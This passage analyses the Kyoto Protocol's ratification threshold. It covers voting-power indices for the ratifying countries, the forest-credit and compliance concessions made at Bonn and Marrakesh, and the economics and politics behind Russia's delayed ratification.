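Canada and Poland together accounted for 6.4 per cent of the counted emissions, just below the new limit. If both had also stayed out, countries with more than another 59 million tonnes between them could have blocked the Protocol. Switzerland and New Zealand, with a combined 69 million tonnes, could then have done so.

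### The running total, 2001 to 2004

The table below gives totals for the deposits in the United Nations record, along with the totals from rounded shares, which most published accounts use.

| Date | Annex I countries ratifying | Total from tonnages (per cent) | Total from rounded shares (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2001 | Romania | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 15 November 2001 | Czech Republic | 2.5 | 2.4 |
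| 23–30 May 2002 | Iceland, Norway | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 31 May 2002 | The 15 EU members, Slovakia | 27.4 | 27.3 |
| 4 June 2002 | Japan | 36.0 | 35.8 |
| 5 July – 21 August 2002 | Latvia, Bulgaria, Hungary | 37.3 | 37.1 |
| 14 October 2002 | Estonia | 37.5 | 37.4 |
| 13 December 2002 | Poland | 40.5 | 40.4 |
| 17 December 2002 | Canada | 43.9 | 43.7 |
| 19 December 2002 | New Zealand | 44.1 | 43.9 |
| 9 July 2003 | Switzerland | 44.4 | 44.2 |
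| 18 November 2004 | Russia | 61.8 | 61.6 |

After the United States rejected the protocol, it could not enter into force without Russia, because the remaining countries together accounted for only 46.5 per cent of the emissions counted toward the threshold. Russia's ratification was not yet enough to meet the threshold, because the countries that had already ratified needed to account for at least 37.6 per cent.

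The New Zealand Herald wrote soon after the Johannesburg summit of August and September 2002 that Russia's share was "both necessary and sufficient". This was slightly early, because the newspaper counted Poland, which did not deposit its instrument of ratification until 13 December. Added to the deposits made by the end of August, Russia's share would have brought the total to 54.7 per cent. Estonia's ratification in October would have raised that to 54.9 per cent, still short of the 55 per cent threshold by ten million tonnes, about a third of Ireland's emissions.

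Russia became the pivotal state on 13 December 2002, when Poland ratified. Canada ratified on 17 December, after a long domestic argument, and New Zealand on 19 December. Both countries took on binding targets, but neither ratification affected when the Protocol could enter into force.

Dessai and colleagues report that 105 countries, with 43.9 per cent of emissions, had ratified by March 2003. That total comes from adding rounded shares. They mistakenly give Russia's share as 17.9 per cent instead of 17.4, but either figure exceeds the roughly 11 per cent still needed.

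After Switzerland ratified in July 2003, the only Annex I countries in the table that had not ratified were Russia, the United States, Australia, Liechtenstein and Monaco. Australia's 2.1 per cent would have brought the total to only 46.5 per cent, and Liechtenstein and Monaco were too small to affect it. The United States could have met the threshold by ratifying at any time after the EU did so on 31 May 2002. As long as it refused, only Russia's ratification could bring the protocol into force. Russia was in the same position as R in the ten-state example after U had announced that it would never ratify.

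In the statement it made on ratifying the Protocol, Russia listed, among the factors it had considered, the fact that the Protocol could enter into force only if Russia ratified. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reproduces the statement in its treaty database.

### Measuring the power of each country

A country's share of emissions is a poor guide to its power over the result. Le Tensorer and Merlin illustrate this in *On the Power Distribution among the Parties of the UNFCCC* with three shareholders who decide by majority. If they hold 51, 48 and 1 per cent of a company, the first decides everything. If they hold 49, 49 and 2 per cent, any two of them form a majority, so the shareholder with 2 per cent has as much power as either of the others.

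The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, measures this power. Imagine that the countries ratify one at a time, in some order. At some point one country's ratification lifts the total to the threshold, and that country is pivotal in that order. A country's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. For country *i* among *n* countries, this is

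index of *i* = sum of *s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!

where the sum runs over every group that misses the threshold without *i* and reaches it with *i*, and *s* is the number of countries in the group.

The calculation below treats the countries left after the US withdrawal as six players: the EU (24.2 per cent), Russia (17.4), Japan (8.5), Canada (3.3), Australia (2.1) and the remaining 14 countries combined (8.3). Treating the EU as one player is reasonable because its members had agreed to meet their targets jointly and deposited their instruments together. The 14 other countries had no such agreement, so combining them is only a simplification.

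Six players can ratify in 720 different orders. In each order, the pivotal player is the one whose ratification meets the threshold, and it is easiest to find by working back from the end. The threshold can be met without players that together hold no more than 8.9 per cent of the emissions counted. Japan, Canada, Australia or the rest can therefore be missing alone, but Canada and Australia are the only pair that can be missing together. If the EU or Russia ratifies last, it is pivotal. If Japan or the rest ratify last, the player just before them is pivotal. If Canada or Australia ratifies last, the player just before it is pivotal, unless that player is the other of the two, in which case the player third from the end is pivotal.

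| Last to ratify | EU pivotal | Russia pivotal | Japan pivotal | The rest pivotal | Canada pivotal | Australia pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Russia | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 24 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| The rest | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Canada | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Australia | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| All orders | 228 | 228 | 84 | 84 | 48 | 48 |
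| Index | 19/60 | 19/60 | 7/60 | 7/60 | 4/60 | 4/60 |

The formula gives the same result. For the EU or Russia the sum is 1/6 + 4/30 + 1/60, which is 19/60.

After the US withdrew, Russia had the same blocking power as the EU, despite its much smaller share of emissions. Any party with more than 8.9 per cent was indispensable, and a larger share gave it no extra power. Canada and Australia also had equal power, because each could block with the same partners.

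Adding the United States as a seventh player shows how much its withdrawal changed. Scores on the index always add up to 100 per cent, so the other countries' combined score was bound to rise when the largest country left. Le Tensorer and Merlin also use a measure from the sociologist James Coleman, whose scores do not have to add up to a fixed total. It gives the percentage of combinations meeting the threshold that would no longer do so if a particular country dropped out. The table applies both measures to the same players.

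| | Share of emissions | Shapley-Shubik index with the US | Index without the US | Coleman's measure with the US | Coleman's measure without the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1 | 41.9 | – | 79 | – |
| EU | 24.2 | 20.2 | 31.7 | 36 | 100 |
| Russia | 17.4 | 16.9 | 31.7 | 32 | 100 |
| Japan | 8.5 | 6.9 | 11.7 | 14 | 67 |
| The rest | 8.3 | 6.9 | 11.7 | 14 | 67 |
| Canada | 3.3 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 7 | 33 |
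| Australia | 2.1 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 7 | 33 |

Before the US withdrew, 56 of the 128 possible combinations of ratifying players met the threshold, and about a third of those would have fallen short without Russia. Afterwards, only 6 of the remaining 64 combinations met it, and all six included Russia.

The published estimates use a different index, from the lawyer John Banzhaf, which counts combinations of countries instead of orders. On this index, Le Tensorer and Merlin give the United States 50.84 per cent of the power over the Protocol, Russia 9.24 and Japan 6.51 when each EU member acts alone. When the EU acts as one, the American figure falls to 41.44 per cent, close to the 41.5 per cent on the same index for the seven players above.

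The agreement is a little surprising because their emissions data differ from the treaty's table. The data include Ukraine and other countries that had no weight under Article 25, which lowers Russia's share to 16.6 per cent. They also list the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Switzerland at about a tenth of their official emissions, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. Neither difference has much effect on a country as large as the United States.

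Lahrach, Le Tensorer and Merlin (2005) conclude in a companion study, *Who benefits from the US withdrawal of the Kyoto Protocol?*, that Japan and Russia gained power when the United States left. The six-player calculation is consistent with this, giving Russia and the EU 25 per cent each on the Banzhaf index and Japan about 17 per cent.

All these measures treat every order or combination as equally likely, so they describe the rule and leave out what governments intended. Once intentions are known, power becomes more concentrated. Suppose the EU and the 14 smaller countries are certain to ratify and the United States is certain not to. Russia's Shapley-Shubik index is then 58 per cent, Japan's is 25 per cent, and Canada's and Australia's are about 8 per cent each. If Australia also refuses, Canada's index drops to zero, and Russia's and Japan's are 50 per cent each. When Japan ratifies,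 Russia's index rises to 100 per cent.

### Would another threshold have avoided this?

The dates on which countries actually ratified show when the Protocol would have met other thresholds.

| Threshold (per cent) | Deciding ratification | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Poland, 13 December 2002 | 13 March 2003 |
| 41 to 43 | Canada, 17 December 2002 | 17 March 2003 |
| 44 | New Zealand, 19 December 2002 | 19 March 2003 |
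| 45 to 61 | Russia, 18 November 2004 | 16 February 2005 |
| 62 or 63 | Australia, 12 December 2007 | 11 March 2008 |
| 64 or more | United States, never | Never |

This assumes that no government would have acted differently under another threshold, which is doubtful for any country whose ratification would have been decisive. At 40 per cent, for instance, Poland might have realised that entry into force depended on it and acted differently.

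A threshold of 50 per cent, the most that the developing countries would accept at Kyoto, would have weakened Japan much more than Russia, which would have kept its veto. Without the United States, other countries with up to 13.9 per cent of emissions could have stayed out without blocking entry into force. Japan and Canada could therefore no longer have blocked it together. With Australia they would have held 14.0 per cent, enough to block it by 13 million tonnes.

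With the 60 per cent threshold that Japan requested in the final plenary, the Protocol would still have entered into force on the same day, but more countries could have blocked it. Without the United States and Australia, the remaining countries' share of emissions would have exceeded that threshold by only 1.8 percentage points, so Canada and Poland would each have had a veto. With a threshold above 63.9 per cent, the United States could have blocked the Protocol alone from the start.

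A share threshold can still be met after any one country refuses if it is no higher than the combined share of all countries except the largest emitter, which was 63.9 per cent for Kyoto. To be met after any two refuse, it must be no higher than the combined share of all countries except the two largest emitters, which was 46.5 per cent. The 55 per cent that Estrada chose lies between these figures, so after the United States, the largest emitter, refused, a refusal by the second largest would block entry into force.

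Another remedy would have been to recalculate the total when a country announced that it would not ratify. Without the United States, the total would have been 8,771 million tonnes, and the countries that had ratified by 4 June 2002 held 56.3 per cent of that, so the Protocol could have entered into force on 2 September 2002 without Russia. However, every large emitter that refused would have made the threshold easier to meet, which would have defeated its purpose.

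The negotiators could also have counted the emissions of all countries, as the United States originally wanted. Le Tensorer and Merlin simulate such a rule for a later treaty, using 1995 emissions of all greenhouse gases. The United States has 19.2 per cent of the total, China 14.0, Russia 6.5 and India 5.4. With a threshold of 55 per cent, these four countries could block entry into force only if all of them refused to ratify. After an American refusal, Russia would have needed both China and India to refuse as well, and neither had much reason to, since ratifying placed no burden on them. But this rule would have allowed the Protocol to take effect without the United States and Russia, even though the remaining countries with targets had produced less than half of Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

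## The concessions made at Bonn and Marrakesh in 2001

Governments were still negotiating the Protocol's detailed rules when the United States rejected it in March 2001. They finished in November, after conferences in Bonn and Marrakesh. By then Japan, Canada and Russia had obtained large credits for their forests, and the EU had given up its proposed limit on emissions trading. Governments had still not decided whether the penalties for missing a target would be legally binding.

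### What was still undecided

Growing forests absorb carbon dioxide, so negotiators call them sinks. Article 3(3) of the 1997 text credited countries for planting trees since 1990 and counted land clearing against them. Article 3(4) left governments to decide later whether other activities, such as managing existing forests, should also earn credit. The United States claimed that managing its existing forests well saved 300 million tonnes of carbon a year. A tonne of carbon is equivalent to 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so full credit would have equalled about 22 per cent of American carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, three times the cut in the American target.

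The text also let countries earn credits by paying for projects that reduced emissions abroad. It did not limit how much of a target a country could meet with these credits or with allowances bought from other countries, and it specified no consequences for missing a target.

Governments had set a conference in The Hague in November 2000 as the deadline for settling these questions, but the talks collapsed. Japan, Canada, Australia and Russia negotiated there as part of the Umbrella Group, which also included the United States. The table compares the positions at The Hague, as Dessai and colleagues describe them, with what governments agreed a year later.

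| | EU at The Hague | Umbrella Group at The Hague | Bonn, July 2001 | Marrakesh, November 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forests | Little credit, and none for projects in developing countries | Generous credit (the United States, Canada and Japan) | Credit up to a ceiling for each country, and limited credit for planting trees in developing countries | Russia's ceiling nearly doubled |
| Trading | A 50 per cent cap on its use | No cap | No cap, but action at home must be "a significant element" | Countries must report on action at home, but keep the right to trade if they fail to |
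| Non-compliance | A strong system, with compulsory payments into a fund | A softer system | A larger cut in the next period, with its legal force undecided | Detailed procedures, with their legal force still undecided |

### The Bonn Agreement

When talks resumed in Bonn on 16 July 2001, Agence Europe's *International negotiations resume whereas hope of agreement in Bonn evaporates* (2001) described Japan as the key country since the American withdrawal. Jan Pronk, the Dutch environment minister who presided, presented a compromise late on Saturday 21 July. Most governments were willing to accept it, but Japan, Canada, Australia and Russia were not. Japan objected most to the section on compliance. Ministers rewrote that section and adopted the rest on Monday morning.

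UNFCCC's *Implementation of the Buenos Aires Plan of Action* (2001), the text of the Bonn Agreement, limits the credit each country could claim for managing its forests. Negotiators first applied an 85 per cent discount to the carbon a forest absorbed, so a forest that absorbed 100 tonnes would earn credit for 15. The discount was meant to exclude growth not caused by recent management, such as growth from extra carbon dioxide in the air. They then applied a cap of 3 per cent, and finally considered "national circumstances", including how much effort a country needed to meet its target.

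The ceilings below are in million tonnes of carbon a year. The final values come from the Marrakesh decision, UNFCCC's *Land use, land-use change and forestry* (2001), and the totals and percentages are calculated from them.

| Country or group | Bonn | Marrakesh | Marrakesh ceiling as a percentage of 1990 carbon dioxide emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 17.63 | 33.00 | 5.1 |
| Japan | 13.00 | 13.00 | 4.1 |
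| Canada | 12.00 | 12.00 | 9.6 |
| Australia | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| The 15 EU members together | 5.17 | 5.17 | 0.6 |
| 17 other countries together | 6.70 | 6.70 | – |
| Total | 54.50 | 69.87 | – |

Germany had the largest of the remaining ceilings, at 1.24, followed by Ukraine (1.11), Romania (1.10), France (0.88), Poland (0.82), Spain (0.67), Austria (0.63) and Sweden (0.58). Slovakia and Switzerland had 0.50 each, and no other country had more than 0.40.

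If the 3 per cent cap refers to base-year emissions, as the limit on tree planting in developing countries does, Canada and Japan received more than the formula allowed. Counting the other five greenhouse gases would make their credits a smaller share of emissions, but Canada's would fall to 3 per cent only if those gases more than tripled its total emissions. For carbon dioxide alone, Canada's target required a cut of 27 million tonnes a year from the 1990 level, while its forest credit was worth up to 44 million. Canada still needed other reductions, because its emissions had grown by 13 per cent between 1990 and 1998 (West Coast Environmental Law, *Sink Solutions*, 2001). But it is easy to see why Brazil, speaking for the developing countries, objected at the start of the Bonn talks that Pronk's text reopened the developed countries' commitments (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 17 July 2001).

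Australia's ceiling on the Bonn list was zero because, according to a footnote, the 1997 text already let it count land clearing in the baseline for its target. The United States took no part in drawing up the list, but another footnote gives an estimated US ceiling of about 28 million tonnes, or 2.1 per cent of the country's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. This was a smaller proportion than Canada, Japan or Russia received.

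The EU dropped its cap on trading. Each country instead had to keep an unsold reserve of allowances equal to 90 per cent of its total allowance or five times its latest annual emissions, whichever was lower. A country emitting at 70 per cent of its allowance could sell the other 30 per cent, while one emitting above its allowance could sell at most 10 per cent. The rule limited the sale of allowances that countries would need themselves, without restricting the sale of a surplus.

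A country that exceeded its target would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne, and would have to stop selling allowances. Negotiators dropped the compulsory payments that the EU had proposed. Japan insisted that countries wait until the first meeting after the Protocol entered into force to decide whether the remaining penalties would be legally binding.

### Russia's second request

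On 25 July, two days after the deal, Russia asked for a footnote making its forest figures preliminary (UNFCCC, *Proposal by the Russian Federation*, 2001). According to Dessai and colleagues, Russia wanted twice as much credit and held up the negotiations for a day. The developing countries, the EU, Japan and Australia insisted on keeping to the 23 July agreement, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported the next day.

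Russia tried again before Marrakesh, requesting 33 million tonnes a year instead of 17.63 million in a submission that the UNFCCC circulated on 10 October. Alexander Bedritsky, the head of Russia's weather and environmental monitoring service, argued that nobody had negotiated the original figures with Russia beforehand, and that Russian experts had derived the new ones from national data. The submission includes neither the data nor the calculation.

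UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), a draft decision dated 9 November, gave Russia 25 million tonnes. A UNFCCC draft dated 10 November, with the same title and document number, gave it 33 million, and the conference adopted that figure the same day. Each draft describes its figure as correcting an error. Neither explains the overnight increase of 8 million tonnes, but bargaining seems a likelier cause than new forest data.

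The increase had little immediate value to Russia. Its emissions were so far below its target that it already expected to hold surplus allowances (emission rights beyond what it would use), so it could only sell the extra forest credits or save allowances for a later period. The American withdrawal had removed a likely large buyer, and more supply would lower the price of the allowances Russia already had. Dessai and colleagues therefore find Russia's insistence on the increase difficult to understand. Russia may have wanted treatment closer to that of Canada, whose ceiling was much larger relative to its emissions.

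A less conspicuous concession at Marrakesh was probably worth more to Russia. Governments agreed that a country would not lose the right to trade because of poor forest data, as it could have under the rules then being discussed. Russia apparently could not meet the forest reporting requirements, so without this change it might have been unable to sell any of its surplus.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20 October* (2001) describes how countries agreed on the rest of the Marrakesh Accords. On 6 November the EU and the Umbrella Group agreed on compliance procedures, including a way for a country to regain the right to trade, which Japan had wanted. Two days later two ministers proposed a package on the remaining questions, which the EU and the developing countries accepted and the Umbrella Group rejected. The version agreed on 10 November limited how much credit from tree planting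 in developing countries a country could save for later periods.

The four countries did not get everything they wanted. Australia and Russia failed to remove a rule that lets one country bring a complaint about another, and a country's right to trade still depended on its accepting the compliance procedures. The Bulletin concludes that the EU and the developing countries gained most from the compliance text, while Dessai and colleagues write that the EU had to give in on compliance at Bonn. Both can be right, because the EU obtained most of the procedures it wanted but no agreement that their results would be legally binding.

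### How far the required cuts fell

Dessai and colleagues cite 2002 modelling by den Elzen and de Moor, who estimated reductions of 755 million tonnes of carbon under the original Protocol and 130 million after Bonn. The American withdrawal accounted for 520 million tonnes of the difference, and the Bonn decisions for the other 105 million.

The American withdrawal therefore accounted for most of the fall in reductions from 755 to 130 million tonnes. It removed 69 per cent of the original reductions, while the concessions removed 14 per cent. The concessions still removed 45 per cent of the 235 million tonnes that the remaining countries would otherwise have cut.

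The split depends somewhat on the order of events, since the same forest rules would have cancelled more tonnes of emission cuts if the United States had stayed and claimed credits too. The estimate also predates Russia's increase at Marrakesh. The economist William Nordhaus, who left out the Bonn rules, found that without the United States the Protocol would reduce global carbon dioxide emissions by only about 1 per cent compared with doing nothing.

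### Did the threshold cause the concessions?

The threshold did not cause the American withdrawal, so it can explain at most the 105 million tonnes. Dessai and colleagues agree with Böhringer and Vogt that new blocking power produced the concessions, and the Bulletin's report from Marrakesh provides direct evidence for this view. It describes Russia, Japan, Australia and Canada "playing the ratification card" and records that Canada told the conference to be responsive to countries whose participation was critical to entry into force.

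The size of each country's credits corresponded only loosely to its power to block the protocol's entry into force. Canada had much less blocking power than Japan, but its ceiling was almost as high as Japan's, and more than twice as high relative to emissions. Canada's forests and the difficulty of its target evidently mattered too.

Canada and Japan had also sided with the United States on forest credits at The Hague, before any country could block the Protocol alone. Their emissions had grown by 10 per cent or more since 1990, so they would have wanted easier targets under any rule for entry into force. That does not explain why the EU refused their demands in November 2000 but gave way the following July.

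New blocking power is one explanation for the EU's concession, but the American withdrawal also made that concession smaller. In 2000, generous forest rules would have applied to a country that claimed 300 million tonnes a year. In 2001, the ceilings for Japan and Canada came to 25 million tonnes a year combined. The EU had also seen one conference fail, and everyone at Bonn understood that a second failure would finish the Protocol. It also wanted Japan in the treaty regardless of Article 25, since an agreement covering little beyond Europe would have achieved less and exposed European industry to more competition.

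The need for consensus may also explain the concessions. The countries had never agreed on a voting rule, so the conference decided by consensus, and any determined government could delay decisions. This helped countries whose emissions did not count toward the share condition. The oil exporters won concessions, and the developing countries obtained three new funds and a promise of 450 million euros a year by 2005. But the conference at The Hague also worked by consensus, so the rule cannot explain why the EU changed its position between the two meetings.

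According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin of 24 July, Raúl Estrada, who had chaired the Kyoto negotiations, gave a different reason for some of the generosity. Reporting on the forest talks at Bonn, he said negotiators had tried to protect the interests of the "Big Absent", the United States, so that it could join later. This may have influenced the general rules, but it does not explain why Japan and Canada received more than the formula gave them, when the estimate for the United States was only 28 million tonnes.

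The best evidence that the threshold influenced the concessions comes from Marrakesh, where two countries asked for new forest figures. Negotiators had left Croatia off the Bonn list by mistake and promised to add its figure later. When Croatia wrote to the conference about the omission, the conference referred the letter to a later meeting. Russia already had a figure, and most other governments had told it in July that the matter was closed, but it received 33 million tonnes before the conference ended. Both requests needed consensus, but Croatia did not count toward the share condition, while the Protocol could not enter into force without Russia. Russia would have had more influence than Croatia in any negotiation, so the comparison cannot isolate the threshold's effect. Still, Russia had been just as influential in July, when the others refused its request. By November, they were trying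 to finish the rules and needed Russia to ratify so that the Protocol could enter into force before the Johannesburg summit the following September.

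## Russia's decision to ratify, 2002 to 2004

Russia's prime minister promised in September 2002 that his country would soon ratify the Protocol, but Russia did so only in November 2004. In between, President Vladimir Putin refused to name a date, his chief economic adviser announced that Russia would not ratify at all, and the European Union gave way on a trade demand it had pressed for years. The delay is harder to explain than the ratification, because Russia's emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry and its target required no cuts.

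### Promises and delays

Douma and Ratsiborinskaya, in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*, trace the public commitments back to October 2001, when Russia and the EU declared at a summit in Brussels that they would work together towards early ratification. Mikhail Kasyanov, the prime minister, told his cabinet in April 2002 that Russia should ratify. At the Johannesburg summit that September, he said it would do so "in the very near future". But Mukhamed Tsikanov, his deputy minister for economic development, said at the same summit that Russia might not ratify because it lacked "the economic stimulus".

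Russia's ratification became decisive only in December 2002, after Poland ratified, and from then on Russia could seek concessions in return. In March 2003 Margot Wallström, the European environment commissioner, flew to Moscow with the Greek and Italian environment ministers to ask Russia to keep its promise to ratify.

On 29 September 2003, Putin opened a World Conference on Climate Change in Moscow, which the organisers had intended as the first meeting of the Protocol's parties. He told the delegates that his government was still studying whether to ratify and would decide "in accordance with the national interests of the Russian Federation". He joked that a warmer Russia would spend less on fur coats, but acknowledged the danger of droughts and floods. Joke Waller-Hunter (2003), who headed the UN climate secretariat, replied in her own speech that she had hoped for at least an approximate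 date. The French president, Jacques Chirac, said that Russia's future relations with the EU depended on ratification, according to Dawn's *Moscow goes back on Kyoto ratification* (2003).

In December Andrei Illarionov, Putin's economic adviser, said that Russia would not ratify. Outsiders disagreed about whether he spoke for Putin. An opinion article in the Japan Times, *Kyoto pact down but not out* (2003), called the announcement "confusing" and treated it as part of a normal national debate. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American lobby group that opposed the treaty, argued in *Russia Isn't Bluffing on Kyoto* that Putin had chosen economic growth over the Protocol and was not holding out for a better offer.

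The attacks became harsher in the spring of 2004, when Illarionov compared the Protocol to the gulag and then to Auschwitz. In May a team from the Russian Academy of Sciences reported that the treaty had no scientific foundation, although more than 250 members of the Academy had signed a petition for ratification the year before. Within days of the report, Putin promised to speed up ratification.

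### What Russia could sell

Russia's target for 2008 to 2012 was its 1990 emissions level, so if it emitted less, it could sell the difference. According to the Russian inventories that Douma and Ratsiborinskaya cite, emissions were 38 per cent below the 1990 level in 1999 and 30 per cent below in 2004. If they had stayed at the 2004 level, Russia would have had about 3.6 billion tonnes of surplus carbon dioxide allowances over the five years, about three times Japan's 1990 emissions.

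Nobody expected emissions to stay at that level, and forecasts of the surplus varied widely. *Russia's Role in the Kyoto Protocol* (Bernard, Paltsev and colleagues, 2003) compares several. The Russian government had told the UN in 1998 that its emissions in 2010 would be 90 to 92 per cent of the 1990 level, while the US Department of Energy expected 72 per cent for the whole former Soviet Union. In most projections, Russia had a surplus of 50 to 180 million tonnes of carbon a year. Ukraine would have another 20 to 70 million, and eastern Europe 40 to 70 million.

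The price of these allowances depended on demand, and the United States would have been by far the largest buyer. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom 2007) cites a 2001 estimate that Russia could earn between 4 and 35 billion dollars a year. By 2004, with the United States out of the protocol, a consultancy put the figure at between 150 million and 2 billion dollars.

Russia could recover part of the loss by selling less. Surplus allowances cost nothing to produce, so a dominant seller earns most by holding sales back until the higher price no longer makes up for the lost volume. Suppose Russia has 180 million tonnes of carbon to sell each year, and the price in dollars per tonne is

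price = 60 − 0.3 × (millions of tonnes sold)

If Russia sells all 180 million tonnes, the price falls to 6 dollars a tonne and it earns 1.1 billion dollars. If it sells only 100 million tonnes, the price is 30 dollars and it earns 3 billion, the most it can get. If the United States rejoins and adds 300 million tonnes of demand at every price, Russia can sell all 180 million tonnes at 96 dollars and earn 17.3 billion, and holding any back would reduce its income.

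The numbers in this example are invented, but research on the real market has found similar results. Bernard and colleagues review studies of the market without the United States. These studies generally found that Russia and Ukraine would do best to sell only about half of their surplus, at 20 to 57 dollars per tonne of carbon.

For their own estimates, they used two models of the world economy, EPPA and GEMINI-E3. They treated Russia and Ukraine as a single seller and assumed the Kyoto targets would stay in place until 2040. The seller could offer all its allowances, limit sales to earn the most in each period, or plan over the whole period and save allowances for later. The prices below are in 1995 dollars per tonne of carbon. The gains are in billions of dollars over the whole period, compared with a Protocol under which Russia could not trade.

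| Russia's strategy | Price in 2010 with the US (EPPA) | Price in 2010 with the US (GEMINI-E3) | Russia's gain with the US | Russia's gain without the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell everything | 80 | 53 | 389 | 147 |
| Limit sales in each period | 97 | 69 | 406 | 239 |
| Limit sales and save for later | 117 | 83 | 411 | 267 |

With the United States in the market, restricting sales of emission allowances would have raised the 2010 price by 21 to 57 per cent, but Russia's overall gain by no more than 6 per cent. Without the United States, restricting sales could have raised Russia's gain by 82 per cent. The US withdrawal therefore gave Russia market power as well as blocking power, but still left it worse off, because its gain under the best strategy was about a third smaller than it would have been with the United States in the market.

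The gains in the table are improvements in Russian welfare over more than thirty years, so they are of little use for estimating what Russia would have earned by 2012. They also depend on Russia and Ukraine acting together, which Bernard and colleagues concede may be unrealistic.

Russia's oil and gas exports complicated the decision further. If Russia held back allowances, the buyers would have to burn less fuel instead, which would lower the price of Russia's oil and gas. In the GEMINI-E3 model's results, a Protocol without trading left Russia worse off than no Protocol, even though Russia did not have to cut its own emissions. This gave the Russian government a good reason to hesitate. Russia would profit only if other countries bought its allowances, and in 2003 there were signs that the EU, Canada and Japan might refuse to buy a surplus that came from economic collapse. The forest credits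 agreed at Marrakesh had also reduced the buyers' need for allowances by about 35 million tonnes of carbon a year.

### Would growth have used up the surplus?

Illarionov argued that the surplus would soon disappear and that Russia would then have to buy allowances or stop growing. Putin had set a goal of doubling Russia's GDP in ten years, which requires growth of about 7.2 per cent a year, and Illarionov claimed that each 1 per cent of growth brought 2 per cent more carbon dioxide. In August 2004 his institute calculated that keeping emissions within the 1990 level until 2012 would limit growth to 1.25 per cent a year.

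If he had been right about the 2 per cent, Russia's emissions would have grown by 14.4 per cent a year. From 30 per cent below the 1990 level in 2004, they would have passed that level in 2007, before the target period began.

Russia's emissions were already growing more slowly than his rule implied. GDP grew by 30 per cent between 1998 and 2003, which under his rule should have raised emissions by about 60 per cent, but they rose by 11 per cent between 1999 and 2004. Although the two periods are a year apart, these figures suggest that each 1 per cent of growth brought roughly 0.4 per cent more emissions. At that rate, a doubling of GDP after 2004 would have taken emissions to about 92 per cent of the 1990 level, still within the target.

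The institute's limit of 1.25 per cent annual growth is even stranger. Growth at that rate would have made the economy about 10 per cent larger by 2012. For emissions to return to their 1990 level over the same eight years, each 1 per cent of growth would have had to raise emissions by about 3.6 per cent, nearly double Illarionov's own figure.

In a direct reply to his institute, economists at Environmental Defense, an American campaign group that supported ratification, estimated that emissions would reach only 86 per cent of the permitted level even if GDP doubled by 2012. Economists at the World Bank, which was not campaigning for ratification, also doubted his model. In February 2007 the Russian government forecast that carbon dioxide emissions would still be about 25 per cent below the 1990 level at the end of 2012, and 10 to 20 per cent below it in 2020.

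Illarionov's other arguments were better. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol* lists his complaints that Russia would find no buyers without the United States, and that the treaty gave Chinese and Indian manufacturers an unfair advantage by exempting them. He overstated the first, but Russia's expected income had fallen sharply. The US Senate had made the second complaint in 1997. He could also reasonably have worried about targets after 2012, when the surplus might be smaller. But ratifying did not commit Russia to any later target, and by 2008 its government was reluctant to accept one, according to Korppoo's *Russia and the post-2012 climate regime* (2008).

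### The trade agreement of May 2004

In 1993, Russia had applied to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules of international trade. An applicant must reach a separate agreement with every member that asks for one. The most important of these members was the EU, which accounted for more than half of Russia's trade. The main dispute was over natural gas. Russia kept the domestic price far below what it charged abroad, and the EU complained that this gave Russian metal and chemical producers an unfair advantage.

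According to The Economist (2004), the EU originally wanted Russia's domestic gas price to equal the export price, which was over 100 dollars per thousand cubic metres. In October 2003, the month after Putin's disappointing speech in Moscow, the EU set six conditions for its consent, all about opening up Russia's energy market.

It settled for much less at the summit in Moscow on 21 May 2004. According to *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO* (2004), an account on a Dutch politics website, prices for industrial users would rise from 27 or 28 dollars to between 37 and 42 by 2006, and to between 49 and 57 by 2010. The price had to cover costs, profits and investment in new gas fields. Households were exempt.

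Western European countries were paying 110 dollars for Russian gas at the time, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). Russian industry would therefore pay only about half of the 2004 export price in 2010. The gap could grow, because long-term export contracts followed the price of oil, while Russia had committed to a fixed range in dollars.

According to the account, the increases were "in line with Russia's own energy strategy". The Russian government had confirmed that strategy in August 2003, nine months before the summit. On the main point in dispute, the EU therefore appears to have accepted roughly what Russia already planned to do.

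Russia also resisted other EU demands. It offered independent firms access to its pipelines but refused to break up the export monopoly of Gazprom, the state-dominated gas company. It had until 2013 to reform the fees it charged European airlines for flying over Siberia. European banks and insurers did not gain the right to open branches freely. A few days later, Pascal Lamy, the EU's trade commissioner, admitted that the EU had not obtained what it wanted, according to Agence Europe's *Lamy regrets Russia's refusal to open up its banking and insurance market* (2004).

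The EU got commitments on tariffs and on services such as telecommunications and transport, and a binding increase in gas prices was worth more than a plan that Russia could drop. Russia's terms of entry to the WTO, agreed in 2011, also included a weaker version of the demand for market pricing. They required Russia to introduce market prices for industrial gas gradually but let it keep regulating household prices, according to The Moscow Times (2011).

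### Was ratification part of the deal?

Putin himself came close to linking ratification to the EU's support for Russia's WTO bid. After the summit he told reporters that the EU "has met us halfway in talks over the WTO", that this was bound to help Russia's position on Kyoto, and that Russia would speed up ratification. But he also said the two issues were not linked, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid*, and he left the date to parliament. EU officials told The Economist that the Russians had never raised Kyoto as a bargaining chip.

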